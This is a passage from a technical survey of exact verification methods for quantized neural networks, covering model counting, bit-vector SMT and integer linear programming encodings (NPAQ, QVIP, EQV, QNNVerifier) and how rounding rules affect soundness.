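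This test is too lenient on NPAQ, because in 36 of the 115 instances the region contains no adversarial examples. The formula then has no solutions, and the solver returns zero without estimating anything. If all 36 count as correct, NPAQ was within range in 53 of the other 79 instances, or 67%. A tool that met its guarantee would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

A difference in definitions is the likelier explanation. In the 2021 comparison, BDD4BNN counted every input that the network assigned a class other than the central image's true class, whereas NPAQ counts inputs assigned a class other than the network's prediction for that image. The two definitions differ whenever the network misclassifies the central image, which happened for 14 of the 40 network-image pairs. In the 2023 extension, Zhang and colleagues adopt NPAQ's definition and mention the change.

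The 2021 paper lists how many inputs two of the networks assigned to each class, so a recount is possible. The last column below assumes that the network gave each misclassified central image the most common wrong class in its neighbourhood. All figures are averages over ten images.

| Network | Radius | NPAQ's estimate | Exact count, true class | Exact count, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
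| 100 inputs, layers of 50 and 20 | 2 | 1,601 | 2,261 | 1,531 |
| 100 inputs, layers of 50 and 20 | 3 | 66,562 | 64,372 | 65,168 |
| 100 inputs, layers of 50 and 20 | 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,829,103 | 1,603,318 |
| 784 inputs, layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 | 2 | 12,083 | 28,736 | 11,839 |

NPAQ's averages are within 5% of the recount in every row. Errors on individual images could still cancel out in an average, but the largest discrepancies disappear, and the 89 of 115 figure is not good evidence against the guarantee. The recount does not affect the speed comparison.

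### Counting for networks with several bits

Research on counting has concentrated on binarized networks, and BDD4BNN's grid does not carry over to networks with several bits.

Another way to organize the count is symbolic execution, a technique from software analysis that runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and records the conditions under which the program takes each branch. In a quantized network, a branch occurs wherever ReLU or clamping might change a value. Along one path, the remaining operations are sums, multiplications by constants and rounding. A model counter finds the number of misclassified inputs on each path, and these numbers can be added because every input follows exactly one path.

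The 6-bit network worked through by hand earlier illustrates the count. The region of radius 8 around the input (10, 2) contains 17 × 11 = 187 inputs. Only the first hidden neuron can branch there, depending on whether 9x₁ − 20x₂ is negative. The path where it is negative contains one adversarial example, (2, 2), and the other path also contains one, (2, 0). Two of the 187 inputs therefore fail, or 1.1%.

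That count is correct only if the device rounds halves up. Many systems round them to the nearest even integer instead. For the input (3, 0), the second hidden neuron's value before rounding is 72/16 = 4.5, which then rounds to 4 instead of 5. The two outputs are 2.75 and 3.375 before rounding. Both round to 3, and the tie goes to the wrong class. With this rounding rule, the same weights have three adversarial examples in the region, so a count, like a proof, applies only to the rounding rule used to compute it.

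The number of paths can double with every neuron that may branch. Restricting the count to a small input region reduces the number of paths because many neurons no longer branch. Alternatively, a program can translate the integer arithmetic into clauses and use an approximate counter. Baluta and colleagues say their framework applies beyond binarized networks, and it requires only that the translation preserve the count. But multi-bit sums and products need larger circuits than counting agreements does, and NPAQ already timed out on some binarized networks with three hidden layers.

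### What a uniform count means

The share of inputs in a region that are adversarial equals the probability of failure only if every input in the region is equally likely. Baluta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both state this assumption, but it rarely holds in practice. Most of the 2^96 images in the trojan experiment look like noise. The trojan works on only 0.19% of them, but it is a serious threat because it works on 77.7% of test images. The fairness figures also give equal weight to every combination of census attributes, including combinations that no real person has.

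Small regions have a less obvious bias, because nearly all of their inputs lie at the edge. With 100 pixels and a radius of 4, 96% of the images differ from the centre in exactly four pixels. Around an image of a 0, the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons has no adversarial examples within distance 2, 18 at distance 3 and 1,299 at distance 4, together 0.03% of the region. If each pixel flips independently with probability 0.1%, the probability of failure is below one in ten million, even if every image more than four flips away fails. If the flip probability is 1%, the probability of failure could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.35%, because five or more flips are then more likely and the count does not cover them.

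Weighted counting can account for some inputs being more likely than others when the distribution is known. Baluta and colleagues propose it as an extension of NPAQ. If input bits flip independently, the computation on a decision diagram changes only in that each node takes a weighted average of its successors' values instead of a plain one. If each input bit of the three-input neuron flips with probability 0.1, the probability of failure around (1, 0, 1) is 2.8%, although half of all inputs fail. However, real disturbances such as blur and shadow affect neighbouring pixels together, and a model of them would need evidence that it is accurate.

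We can still use uniform counts to compare networks, as Baluta and colleagues do, but the ranking may depend on the region. In their robustness table, the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons has a smaller share of adversarial examples than the single-layer network up to distance 4, but a larger share at distance 5, where counting timed out for four of its images. A small share offers little protection against an attacker who can search for failures, because one adversarial example is enough.

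An exact count and limited knowledge of the input distribution are enough to bound the probability of failure. Within the region, this probability is at most the number of adversarial examples multiplied by the probability of the most likely one. The image of a 7 with a variable top row has 110 adversarial examples, so the probability of failure is at most 110 times the probability of the most likely example. If the count is zero, the probability of failure within the region is zero under every distribution.

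## Bit-vector solving for networks with several bits

The cardinality constraints that describe a binarized neuron are not enough for a multi-bit neuron, which multiplies, adds and rounds. An SMT solver for bit-vectors can handle this arithmetic directly because it supports a processor's operations, such as addition, multiplication, comparison and shifting. Giacobbe and colleagues used such a solver to build the first bit-exact verifier for multi-bit networks.

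### From a layer to a formula

Their encoding gives each neuron three bit-vector variables:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

v = b + (u shifted right by F places)

y = 0 if v is negative, M if v is at least M, and v otherwise.

F is the number of fractional bits and M is the largest output. The shift rounds down. The complete formula combines these definitions for all neurons with the input limits and the condition that some other class scores higher than the correct one.

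In the 6-bit network worked through by hand earlier, the first hidden neuron's u for the input (10, 2) is 50, or 110010 in binary. Shifting it right by four places leaves 11, or 3 in decimal.

To solve such a formula exactly, the solver reduces it to Boolean logic, a step called bit-blasting. It replaces each bit with a Boolean variable and each operation with the circuit a chip would use, then passes the resulting clauses to a SAT solver. A shift by a fixed number of places adds no clauses because it only relabels the bits. An addition needs one small circuit per bit, described by fourteen clauses, to compute one digit of the sum and a carry for the next. Multiplying by a constant means adding shifted copies, so 9x becomes 8x + x, and a weight with more 1s in its binary form needs more additions.

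The 890-neuron MNIST network that Giacobbe and colleagues verified has 52,544 weights, and each weight adds a multiplication and an addition to the formula. If the sums in the first layer are 23 bits wide, the additions alone produce about 17 million clauses before any simplification.

Carries make these clauses hard to solve as well as numerous. A high bit of a sum can depend on every lower bit of every product. A simple fact such as "this sum is at most 100" involves many bits at once, and a SAT solver that tries values for one bit at a time has no direct way to use it.

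### Balanced sums

Whether the method worked depended on the order of the additions. If the formula adds the 784 products of a first-layer neuron one after another, the first product passes through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues repeatedly split the list in half and add the sums of the halves. This takes the same number of additions, but no product passes through more than ten, and the result is the same because integer addition is exact. Their solver, Boolector, timed out on every benchmark with the one-by-one order but settled most of them with the balanced order.

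It was still slow. For the 890-neuron MNIST network, the median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. The whole experiment used 8,009 hours of processor time, while Reluplex settled most of the real-valued cases almost instantly. On the 6-bit convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, 34 of 195 checks at radius 2 reached the 24-hour limit, and most checks of a 7-bit version timed out. (Reluplex failed on the real-valued version of that network too, because of numerical instability, a problem that exact bit-vector arithmetic doesn't have.)

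Solvers can also run out of time on small networks if the input region is large. Giacobbe and colleagues compared versions of a 53-neuron controller that balances a pole on a cart, using widths from 6 to 10 bits. They put two versions into one formula and searched for the largest difference between their outputs. Every comparison finished for a narrow set of starting positions, but for a wider set based on simulated runs, every comparison between the 10-bit version and one with fewer bits timed out.

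### A common language for fixed-point arithmetic

An encoding like this one fixes how numbers are rounded and how overflow is handled when they don't fit. In *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic*, Baranowski, He and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier work on fixed-point programs relied on custom definitions, which made it hard to compare techniques and reuse implementations. They propose a standard SMT theory with several models of rounding and overflow. The overflow model can change the result of a calculation. With unsigned 6-bit integers, for example, 60 + 10 is 63 if the device clamps and 6 if it wraps around.

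Henzinger and colleagues consider the theory a very natural way to express quantized networks. However, Baranowski and colleagues supplied only prototype solvers for it, which limited the size of the networks they could verify. Their work states the problem more precisely but does not provide a faster way to solve it.

### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić try to speed up the bit-vector method in the same paper that proves the problem PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications. They start with interval analysis of the input region. Clamping helps because it stops the bounds from growing without limit from layer to layer.

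The bounds show which branches of the clamping step can never occur. For outputs between 0 and 63, the simplification works as follows:

| Possible values before clamping | What the formula keeps |
|---|---|
| Never above 0 | The constant 0 |
| Never below 63 | The constant 63 |
| Always from 0 to 63 | The value itself, with no branch |
| Sometimes below 0, never above 63 | Only the lower clamp |
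| Never below 0, sometimes above 63 | Only the upper clamp |
| Sometimes below 0, sometimes above 63 | Both clamps |

(For the third row, the paper prints a weaker condition that nearly every interval would meet, apparently by mistake. The condition in the table is the one that preserves the network's output.)

The small network has four neurons with two clamps each. In the region of radius 4 around (10, 2), the first hidden neuron's value can be negative before clamping but never exceeds 8. The other three neurons always stay between 0 and 63. Seven of the eight clamps therefore disappear, leaving the solver one branch to consider.

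The same bounds determine how many bits each sum needs. Without them, a sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs

2k + log₂ n + 1

bits, rounded up, to rule out overflow. If the sum lies between l and u, it needs only

1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1)

bits, again rounded up. For the first hidden neuron of the small network, k is 6 and n is 2, so the general formula gives 14 bits. Within the region, its sum lies between −66 and 126, and 8 bits are enough.

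The remaining simplification reuses multiplications. All connections that leave a neuron multiply the same value x, so if the formula already contains 3x, the program can get 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left. The program sorts the weights by size and, for each one, looks for an earlier product that it can copy, negate or shift. Low precision makes matches common. Signed 6-bit weights range from −32 to 31, so in principle shifts and changes of sign can produce every product from x and the 15 odd multiples 3x, 5x, …, 31x. A pixel connected to 64 neurons would then need at most 15 multiplications instead of 64.

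### How much the simplifications helped

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a network they trained for 6-bit arithmetic. It has 52,650 parameters and the same layer sizes as the 890-neuron network (784, 64, 32 and 10). Their baseline was the encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues. Both methods ran on CaDiCaL, a recent SAT solver, and the table shows how many cases each one settled.

| Radius | MNIST: cases | Baseline | Simplified | Fashion-MNIST: cases | Baseline | Simplified |
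|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 | 90 | 7 | 73 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 | 43 | 1 | 27 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 | 44 | 0 | 18 |

At radius 4, the simplified method settled 55.7% of the MNIST cases, and the baseline settled 1.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the simplified method settled 40.9% of the cases, and the baseline settled none. As in the early SAT results, these figures count both proofs of robustness and adversarial examples. The share of unsettled cases grew steadily with the radius, and ILP methods later outperformed SMT solving.

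Part of the progress came from changing the SAT solver. With the older Lingeling, the baseline settled 63 MNIST cases at radius 1 and none at any larger radius. The median time for a settled MNIST case was 8,803 seconds with Lingeling, 2,798 with CaDiCaL and 5 with the simplifications added. The reported speedup of three orders of magnitude includes the change of solver, and the simplifications account for a factor of about 560. That factor probably understates their effect, because the cases the baseline settled were mostly easy ones at radius 1.

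To separate the contributions, Henzinger and colleagues switched off one technique at a time on the 391 MNIST cases:

| Version | Cases settled | Total time on settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything enabled | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without reusing multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimum bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |
| Without branch removal | 88 | 83.2 hours |

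Interval analysis and the branch removal that depends on it brought nearly all the gain. Reusing multiplications and trimming bits made the formula smaller, but each added only two or three cases.

Reusing multiplications and minimizing bit widths may even do harm when the branches remain. The baseline, with none of the techniques, settled 115 of the same cases. The version without interval analysis, which presumably keeps only the reuse of multiplications, settled 107. The version without branch removal, which keeps both reuse and minimum widths, settled 88. Henzinger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. Boolector first runs a fast, incomplete search on the bit-vectors and turns to bit-blasting only if that search fails. Shared products and smaller widths simplify the bit-blasted formula, but they also create dependencies between variables that can hinder the initial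 search.

### Counting levels instead of adding numbers

Another approach avoids binary arithmetic. Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023), in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*, restrict weights to −1, 0 and 1 but allow neuron outputs to take several evenly spaced levels, which in their experiments are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Four Boolean variables represent such an output, one for each threshold between neighbouring levels, and a variable is true if the output reaches its threshold. For example, an output of 0.5 makes three of the variables true.

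This turns a weighted sum back into a count. Suppose a neuron has weights +1 and −1, inputs 0.5 and −0.5, and no bias or batch normalization. The first input contributes three true literals. The weight −1 negates the second input's variables, which contributes three more, so six of the eight literals are true. The sum is half this count minus 2, or 1, the same as 0.5 − (−0.5). The four variables of the neuron's own output are true if at least three, four, five and six literals are true, respectively. All four are true here, so the output is 1. Each neuron becomes several cardinality constraints over the same literals, which solvers designed for binarized networks can handle.

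However, the number of Boolean variables doubles with each additional bit. An 8-bit output would need 256 variables, whereas a bit-vector needs eight. Kovásznai and colleagues tested a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons and 91% accuracy on MNIST, using 20 images at radii of 1, 3 and 5. With a limit of 20 minutes on a laptop processor, the solver MiniCARD settled all but one case. It found an adversarial example in every case it settled, so the experiment shows that the encoding can find failures in a network of this size, but not that it can prove robustness.

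### Verifying the source code

A verifier can also start from the program that runs on the device. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as ordinary C code and checks it with ESBMC, a tool for finding errors in C programs. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) makes the method available as an open-source tool.

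QNNVerifier first converts a trained model to C. The user replaces the input with unknown values, restricts them with "assume" statements and writes the property to prove as an "assert" statement. Frama-C, an existing C code analyser, computes an interval for each neuron, and QNNVerifier inserts these intervals as further assumptions. QNNVerifier also replaces each arithmetic operation with a function that reproduces fixed-point arithmetic at the chosen width. ESBMC then translates the program into a formula for an SMT solver. ESBMC also accepts floating-point code because it can express floating-point operations as bit-vector operations (Gadelha, Menezes and colleagues, 2020, *ESBMC*).

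The order of these steps affects soundness because ESBMC ignores any execution that violates an assumption. If Frama-C analyses the floating-point code and rounding then pushes a fixed-point value outside its interval, ESBMC will ignore that execution, even if it leads to an adversarial example. Sena and colleagues describe converting the arithmetic before computing the intervals, which avoids the problem, but the published workflow for QNNVerifier lists the two steps in the opposite order.

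The method also handles curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It replaces them with look-up tables. If a function's slope is at most λ over an interval of length L, a table with 1 + Lλ/ε evenly spaced entries keeps the error below ε. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so an error of 0.01 between −20 and 20 requires 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries. A proof about the table applies to the device only if the device uses the same table or the approximation error cannot affect the property. Sena and colleagues acknowledge that this error could cause their method to give a wrong answer. Refining the table from one decimal place to two changed one of 156 verdicts from unsafe to safe. With three decimal places, 66 of the 156 checks ran out of memory.

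Those 156 checks involved two very small networks. One has four inputs and seven hidden neurons and classifies iris flowers. The other has 14 hidden neurons and recognizes vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels. As in the experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, interval analysis made a large difference. Frama-C's intervals made some proofs up to a hundred times faster but did not speed up the search for adversarial examples. The choice of SMT solver mattered about as much. Yices was up to a hundred times faster than Boolector, and Z3 failed to complete most runs. Rewriting the C code to add products in a balanced order changed little, because ESBMC already rearranges long sums.

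For a larger test, Sena and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 hidden neurons. (Both papers give 300 neurons per layer, but the code printed in the QNNVerifier paper has 50.) Sena and colleagues proved one safety property for all 45. Of two verifiers that analysed the real-valued versions, Neurify also proved all 45, while Marabou timed out on 13.

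This is weaker evidence of scalability than it appears. Sena and colleagues chose the property because the existing tools timed out on it least often. They also used a 32-bit format with 28 integer bits and four fractional bits, so the smallest positive number is 1/16. The code in the QNNVerifier paper contains weights such as 0.026, which are less than half of that, so they round to zero. The verified networks may therefore be much cruder than the real-valued ones that Marabou and Neurify analysed, and possibly easier to verify.

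Later benchmarks tested whether general-purpose software verifiers can handle neural network code. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contains 607 properties to check in C code that includes 32 networks, and leading verifiers struggled to give correct answers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* to 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answer for each program in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input.

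The eight verifiers tested gave, on average, a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest. Roughly one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong, which is a more serious problem for a verifier than running out of time. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They only partly support mathematical functions, and supplying explicit code for those functions hardly helped.

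These programs all use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can change how even a simple function behaves. The activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. Integer code avoids this kind of rounding and needs simpler circuits, so the 2025 results don't directly measure how well the same tools would verify a quantized network. Most of the verifiers also did much better on the original benchmark within a year of its release, although the expanded version has so far had a more moderate effect.

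## Integer linear programming for networks with several bits

Bit-blasting turns a statement such as "this sum is at most 100" into a condition on many separate bits, while integer linear programming (ILP) expresses it as one inequality. Two groups used this advantage in 2022 to verify multi-bit networks. Zhang and colleagues built the tool QVIP, and Mistry and colleagues developed a mixed-integer encoding.

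An ILP solver first drops the requirement that variables be integers, because linear inequalities over the real numbers are much easier to solve. If a variable that should be an integer comes out as 2.4, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one where the variable is at most 2 and one where it is at least 3, and continues in each. It abandons a branch when the inequalities have no solution even over the real numbers. If every branch ends this way, no adversarial example exists and the network is robust. To use this method, we must express rounding and clamping as linear inequalities.

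### A neuron as a staircase

In the small 6-bit network used as an example earlier, the first hidden neuron computes z = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, rounds it and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 63. As a function of z, the output y is a staircase with 64 steps. It is 0 for z below 0.5, 1 from 0.5 up to 1.5, and so on until it reaches 63 at 62.5. QVIP gives each step a Boolean variable, v₀ to v₆₃, and adds four constraints:

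v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1

y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃

z < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + … + 62.5v₆₂ + Mv₆₃

z ≥ −Mv₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₃

M is a number so large that z always lies between −M and M. The first constraint selects one step, the second sets y to the height of that step, and the other two require z to lie on it. For the input (10, 2), z is 3.125. Selecting v₃ sets y to 3 and requires 2.5 ≤ z < 3.5, which holds. Selecting v₄ would violate the constraints because it requires z to be at least 3.5.

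QVIP uses the commercial solver Gurobi, which does not accept strict inequalities. QVIP therefore replaces "z is less than the edge of the step" with "z + ε is at most the edge". Both z and the edge are multiples of 1/16 here, so the two conditions are equivalent for any positive ε below 1/16.

The input region can be encoded with bounds alone. For radius 4 around (10, 2), the bounds are 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6. QVIP can also limit the number of pixels that change or the sum of the changes, and it can use Euclidean distance because Gurobi supports quadratic constraints.

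The network assigns (10, 2) to the second class and gives ties to the first. If the outputs are o₁ and o₂, the class changes exactly when o₁ ≥ o₂. With more classes, QVIP introduces a Boolean cᵢ for each class i other than the original class g. For classes that come before g in the list, the constraint is

oᵢ ≥ o_g + M(cᵢ − 1).

If cᵢ is 1, class i must score at least as high as g, or at least 1 higher if it comes after g, because classes after g lose ties. If cᵢ is 0, the right-hand side is so low that the constraint has no effect. A final constraint requires at least one cᵢ to be 1.

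A QVIP encoding has at most four constraints per neuron, but it uses one Boolean for each step of a neuron's output. The number of Booleans therefore doubles with each additional bit, and a 10-bit neuron needs 1,024. Interval analysis removes the steps that no input in the region can reach. At radius 4, the first hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 8, so 9 of its 64 steps remain. The other hidden neuron has 19 steps left, and the two outputs have 12 and 15. The network then needs 55 Booleans instead of 256.

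### What QVIP verified

QVIP's test networks have 858 to 894 neurons, but 784 of these are input pixels, so only 74 to 110 neurons compute anything. The MNIST networks use 4 to 10 bits and classify 96.8% to 97.6% of test images correctly. The table compares the share of 6-bit cases settled within two hours by QVIP, running on one processor thread, and by the SMT method of Henzinger and colleagues.

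| Dataset and hidden layers | SMT, radius 1 | QVIP, radius 1 | SMT, radius 4 | QVIP, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 | 100% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| MNIST, 100 | 83.7% | 100% | 0% | 80.8% |
| MNIST, 64 and 32 | 42% | 98% | 0% | 20.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 | 87.4% | 100% | 40.9% | 97.7% |

(The networks in the first and last rows come from Henzinger and colleagues, who describe an additional layer of 32 neurons.)

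On the cases that the SMT method settled at radii 1 to 4, it took about 49,000 seconds in total, while QVIP took 146 seconds, making it about 340 times faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else operations in the bit-vector formula slow the SMT solver down. Neither method could solve one other case, even with a 24-hour limit.

Adding a layer of 32 neurons reduced QVIP's success rate at radius 4 from 100% to 20%. Bit width had a more surprising effect. The next table gives the share of cases that QVIP settled on MNIST networks with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, using 28 threads and the same two-hour limit.

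| Bits | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 6 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 44.9% | 26% | 32.7% | 75% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 24.5% | 4% | 10.2% | 29.8% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At radius 6, a settled case took an average of 3,658 seconds at 6 bits and half a second at 8 bits, although an 8-bit neuron has four times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that cases are hardest near the largest radius at which the network is robust. The 8- and 10-bit networks were more robust, so a radius of 6 was probably well below that limit for most images. But each row describes a single trained network, so another training run might give a different pattern.

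QVIP was the first tool to handle radii up to 30, but when it settles a case at that radius, it usually does so by finding an adversarial example. In a separate test on the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons, none of the 100 images was robust at radius 30.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the maximum robustness radius, the largest radius at which an image has no adversarial example. Maximizing the radius directly with the solver worked only for small networks, so QVIP instead checks robustness at a series of fixed radii. For the input (10, 2) of the small network, it would check radius 1 (robust), 10 (not robust), 5 (robust), 7 (robust) and 8 (not robust), and return 7.

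With a limit of two hours per image, this search finished for 68 of 100 MNIST images on a 6-bit network and 59 on a 4-bit network, both with 64 hidden neurons. The average radius was 9 grey levels at 6 bits and 5 at 4 bits. These averages exclude the images whose searches didn't finish, which may have quite different radii.

### Rounding with two inequalities

The encoding by Mistry and colleagues needs no staircase. It models a device that rounds down, using an integer variable y and the constraints

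z − offset ≤ y ≤ z.

For instance, shifting 55 right by two places divides it by 4, giving 13.75, and rounds down to 13. With an offset of 0.75, the integer y must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13. For a shift by F places, any offset that is at least 1 − 2^−F and less than 1 allows exactly one value of y.

A wrong offset can produce a false proof. With an offset of 0.7, y would have to be an integer between 13.05 and 13.75. No such integer exists, so the solver would find no solution and the verifier would report that the network is robust. The same would happen in QVIP if ε were too large.

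Clamping uses a standard device called the big-M method. If g is the rounded value and h = max(0, g), a variable b that is either 0 or 1 chooses between the two cases:

h ≥ g, h ≥ 0, h ≤ g + Mb, h ≤ M(1 − b).

If b is 0, h must equal g, and if b is 1, h must be 0. Clamping at the upper end works the same way. Gurobi offers "indicator constraints", which apply only when a chosen Boolean has a given value, so they don't need M. The encoding allows each neuron to have its own fixed-point format, but it assumes that overflowing values clamp rather than wrap around.

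Mistry and colleagues compared this mixed-integer encoding with the bit-vector version of the fixed-point theory by Baranowski and colleagues. On 315 queries about four MNIST networks, the mixed-integer method settled 290 with one thread and all 315 with eight. The bit-vector method ran out of time or memory on every query. Its running time rose steeply with the number of bits, but the mixed-integer method's stayed fairly stable. This is because Gurobi stores every variable as a 64-bit floating-point number regardless of the network's format.

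The results were different on the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where Mistry and colleagues checked four properties per network. The mixed-integer method timed out on 40 queries with one thread and 20 with eight, but the bit-vector method timed out on only five. On the queries that finished, the mixed-integer method was 2.5 times faster with one thread and 13 times faster with eight. Mistry and colleagues suggest that the single-threaded solver got stuck in an unpromising part of the search. The advantage of ILP over bit-vectors therefore depends on the network and the property.

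### Networks quantized by PyTorch

Both of these encodings assume fixed-point numbers. Huang and colleagues wanted to verify networks that use PyTorch's arbitrary scales and zero points. Their tool, EQV, represents a neuron's value before rounding as

t = z₃ + (s₁s₂/s₃) · Σ (q₁ − z₁)(q₂ − z₂) + b,

which is the earlier formula for an integer layer with a bias b. Two inequalities then round t to an integer q:

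q − t ≤ 0.5 and t − q ≤ 0.5 − ε.

If t is 66.65, q must be an integer between 66.15 + ε and 67.15, so it is 67. The small constant ε makes halves round up. EQV encodes clamping with the big-M method. It also merges ReLU into the clamping step and batch normalization into the weights, as the quantization software does.

Huang and colleagues correctly say that QVIP's piecewise constraints introduce many redundant variables. If z is on a step between the first and last steps of the staircase, QVIP's two constraints on z reduce to y − 0.5 ≤ z < y + 0.5. Only one integer y satisfies them, so declaring y an integer makes the 62 Booleans for the middle steps unnecessary.

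The two inequalities also let a linear-programming solver decide the small network's case at radius 4 without branching. By adding inequalities together, the solver can show that the second output's lead is too large for rounding to erase. This is the earlier argument that could not be made with interval analysis.

Before it runs the ILP solver, EQV tries two faster methods. One searches for an adversarial example by following derivatives. EQV handles rounding much as quantization-aware training does: in a copy of the network, it replaces each rounding step with

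round(x) + x − detach(x).

PyTorch's detach function returns the value of x but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. The expression therefore equals round(x), but its derivative is 1. Deleting the rounding steps would also give usable derivatives in a single layer, but the error would accumulate over several layers because each layer would receive the wrong values. The search takes seven steps, each changing the pixels by one seventh of the radius in the direction that increases the network's error.

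The other method computes bounds on each neuron with Marabou. Huang and colleagues added support for rounding, which moves a bound by at most 0.5, and for clamping, which they express as two ReLUs because Marabou already handles ReLUs well. The bounds alone sometimes prove robustness. Otherwise, EQV passes them to the ILP solver, where they can show that some neurons always or never clamp.

### How far EQV scales

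Huang and colleagues tested EQV on 100 MNIST images per network. With 30 minutes per image, it gave these percentages of images proved robust, shown to have an adversarial example, and left undecided:

| Hidden layers | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| 100, 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 93 / 3 / 4 | 45 / 6 / 49 | 0 / 46 / 54 |
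| 256, 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
| 512, 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

(Where the figures add up to less than 100, the rest are presumably images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.)

The largest network has 1,818 neurons including inputs, about twice as many as QVIP's largest. EQV proved 88% of its images robust at a radius of 4 out of 255 grey levels, but left 82% undecided at a radius of 8.

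An experiment with a five-minute limit shows what each part of EQV contributes. The table gives the number of timeouts among 100 images.

| Hidden layers and radius | ILP alone | ILP with bounds | ILP with bounds and gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, 512; radius 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| 100, 100, 100; radius 4 | 95 | 8 | 5 |
| 100, 100, 100; radius 16 | 99 | 99 | 54 |
| 256, 256; radius 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |

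The exact solver alone settled almost no cases on these networks. At radius 4, nearly all of the improvement came from Marabou's bounds. At radius 16, it came from the gradient search, which can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that none exist. Radii in between are the hardest, because the bounds are too loose for a proof and adversarial examples are rare or absent.

Extra threads and longer time limits helped less than better bounds. Using 20 threads for the ILP solver with bounds improved efficiency by less than 10%. Raising the time limit from five minutes to 30 reduced the undecided images on the largest network at radius 8 only from 87 to 82, but on the smaller network with two layers of 100 neurons, it reduced them from 32 to 16 at the same radius.

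Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP at radius 4 with the five-minute limit. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images and EQV on none. With two such layers, QVIP timed out on all 100 and EQV on three. QVIP cannot handle PyTorch's scheme, so they gave it networks with the same layer sizes but different weights and arithmetic, and they offer the comparison only for reference. In QVIP's own experiments, an 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons took an average of 0.26 seconds per image at radius 4, with no timeouts. Those experiments used 28 threads, which explains some of the difference, but the weights evidently matter a great deal.

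The results of Mistry and colleagues should also be compared with EQV's cautiously. They settled every query within an hour on two networks, each with two layers of 256 neurons, while EQV left 51% of images undecided on a network of that size at radius 8. One of the two networks had inputs in steps of 1/32 and a radius of 0.05. If pixels run from 0 to 1, each pixel can then take at most five values in the region, compared with up to 17 for 8-bit pixels at radius 8.

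### Ties and rescaling

All three papers describe their encodings as exact. The encodings are exact for the arithmetic that each paper defines, but a proof is useful only if the device performs the same arithmetic.

The rounding rule affects the small network's maximum robustness radius as well as its number of adversarial examples. QVIP rounds halves up, which gives a maximum radius of 7 around (10, 2). On a device that rounds halves to the nearest even integer, (3, 0) is an adversarial example at distance 7, so the maximum radius is 6. It is also 6 on a device that always rounds down. QVIP's proof of robustness at radius 7 would therefore not hold on either device.

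Ties, where a value falls exactly halfway between two integers, are fairly common in fixed-point networks. In the first layer of QVIP's test networks, the device divides each sum by 512, so about one sum in 512 should produce a tie. Ties are rarer with PyTorch's arbitrary scales. EQV rounds ties up, and Huang and colleagues do not report checking the encoding's outputs against PyTorch's.

Rescaling raises a similar problem. EQV treats the factor s₁s₂/s₃ as an exact constant, but a device may multiply by it in 32-bit floating point or replace it with an integer multiplication and a shift. If the exact result is very close to halfway between two integers, the device can then round it in the other direction. EQV also adds the bias after rescaling, so a device that adds it to the integer sum before rescaling may get a different rounded result. Jia and Rinard made the general point in 2020, for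 floating-point networks, that even an exact solver's result is valid only for an exact implementation of the network.

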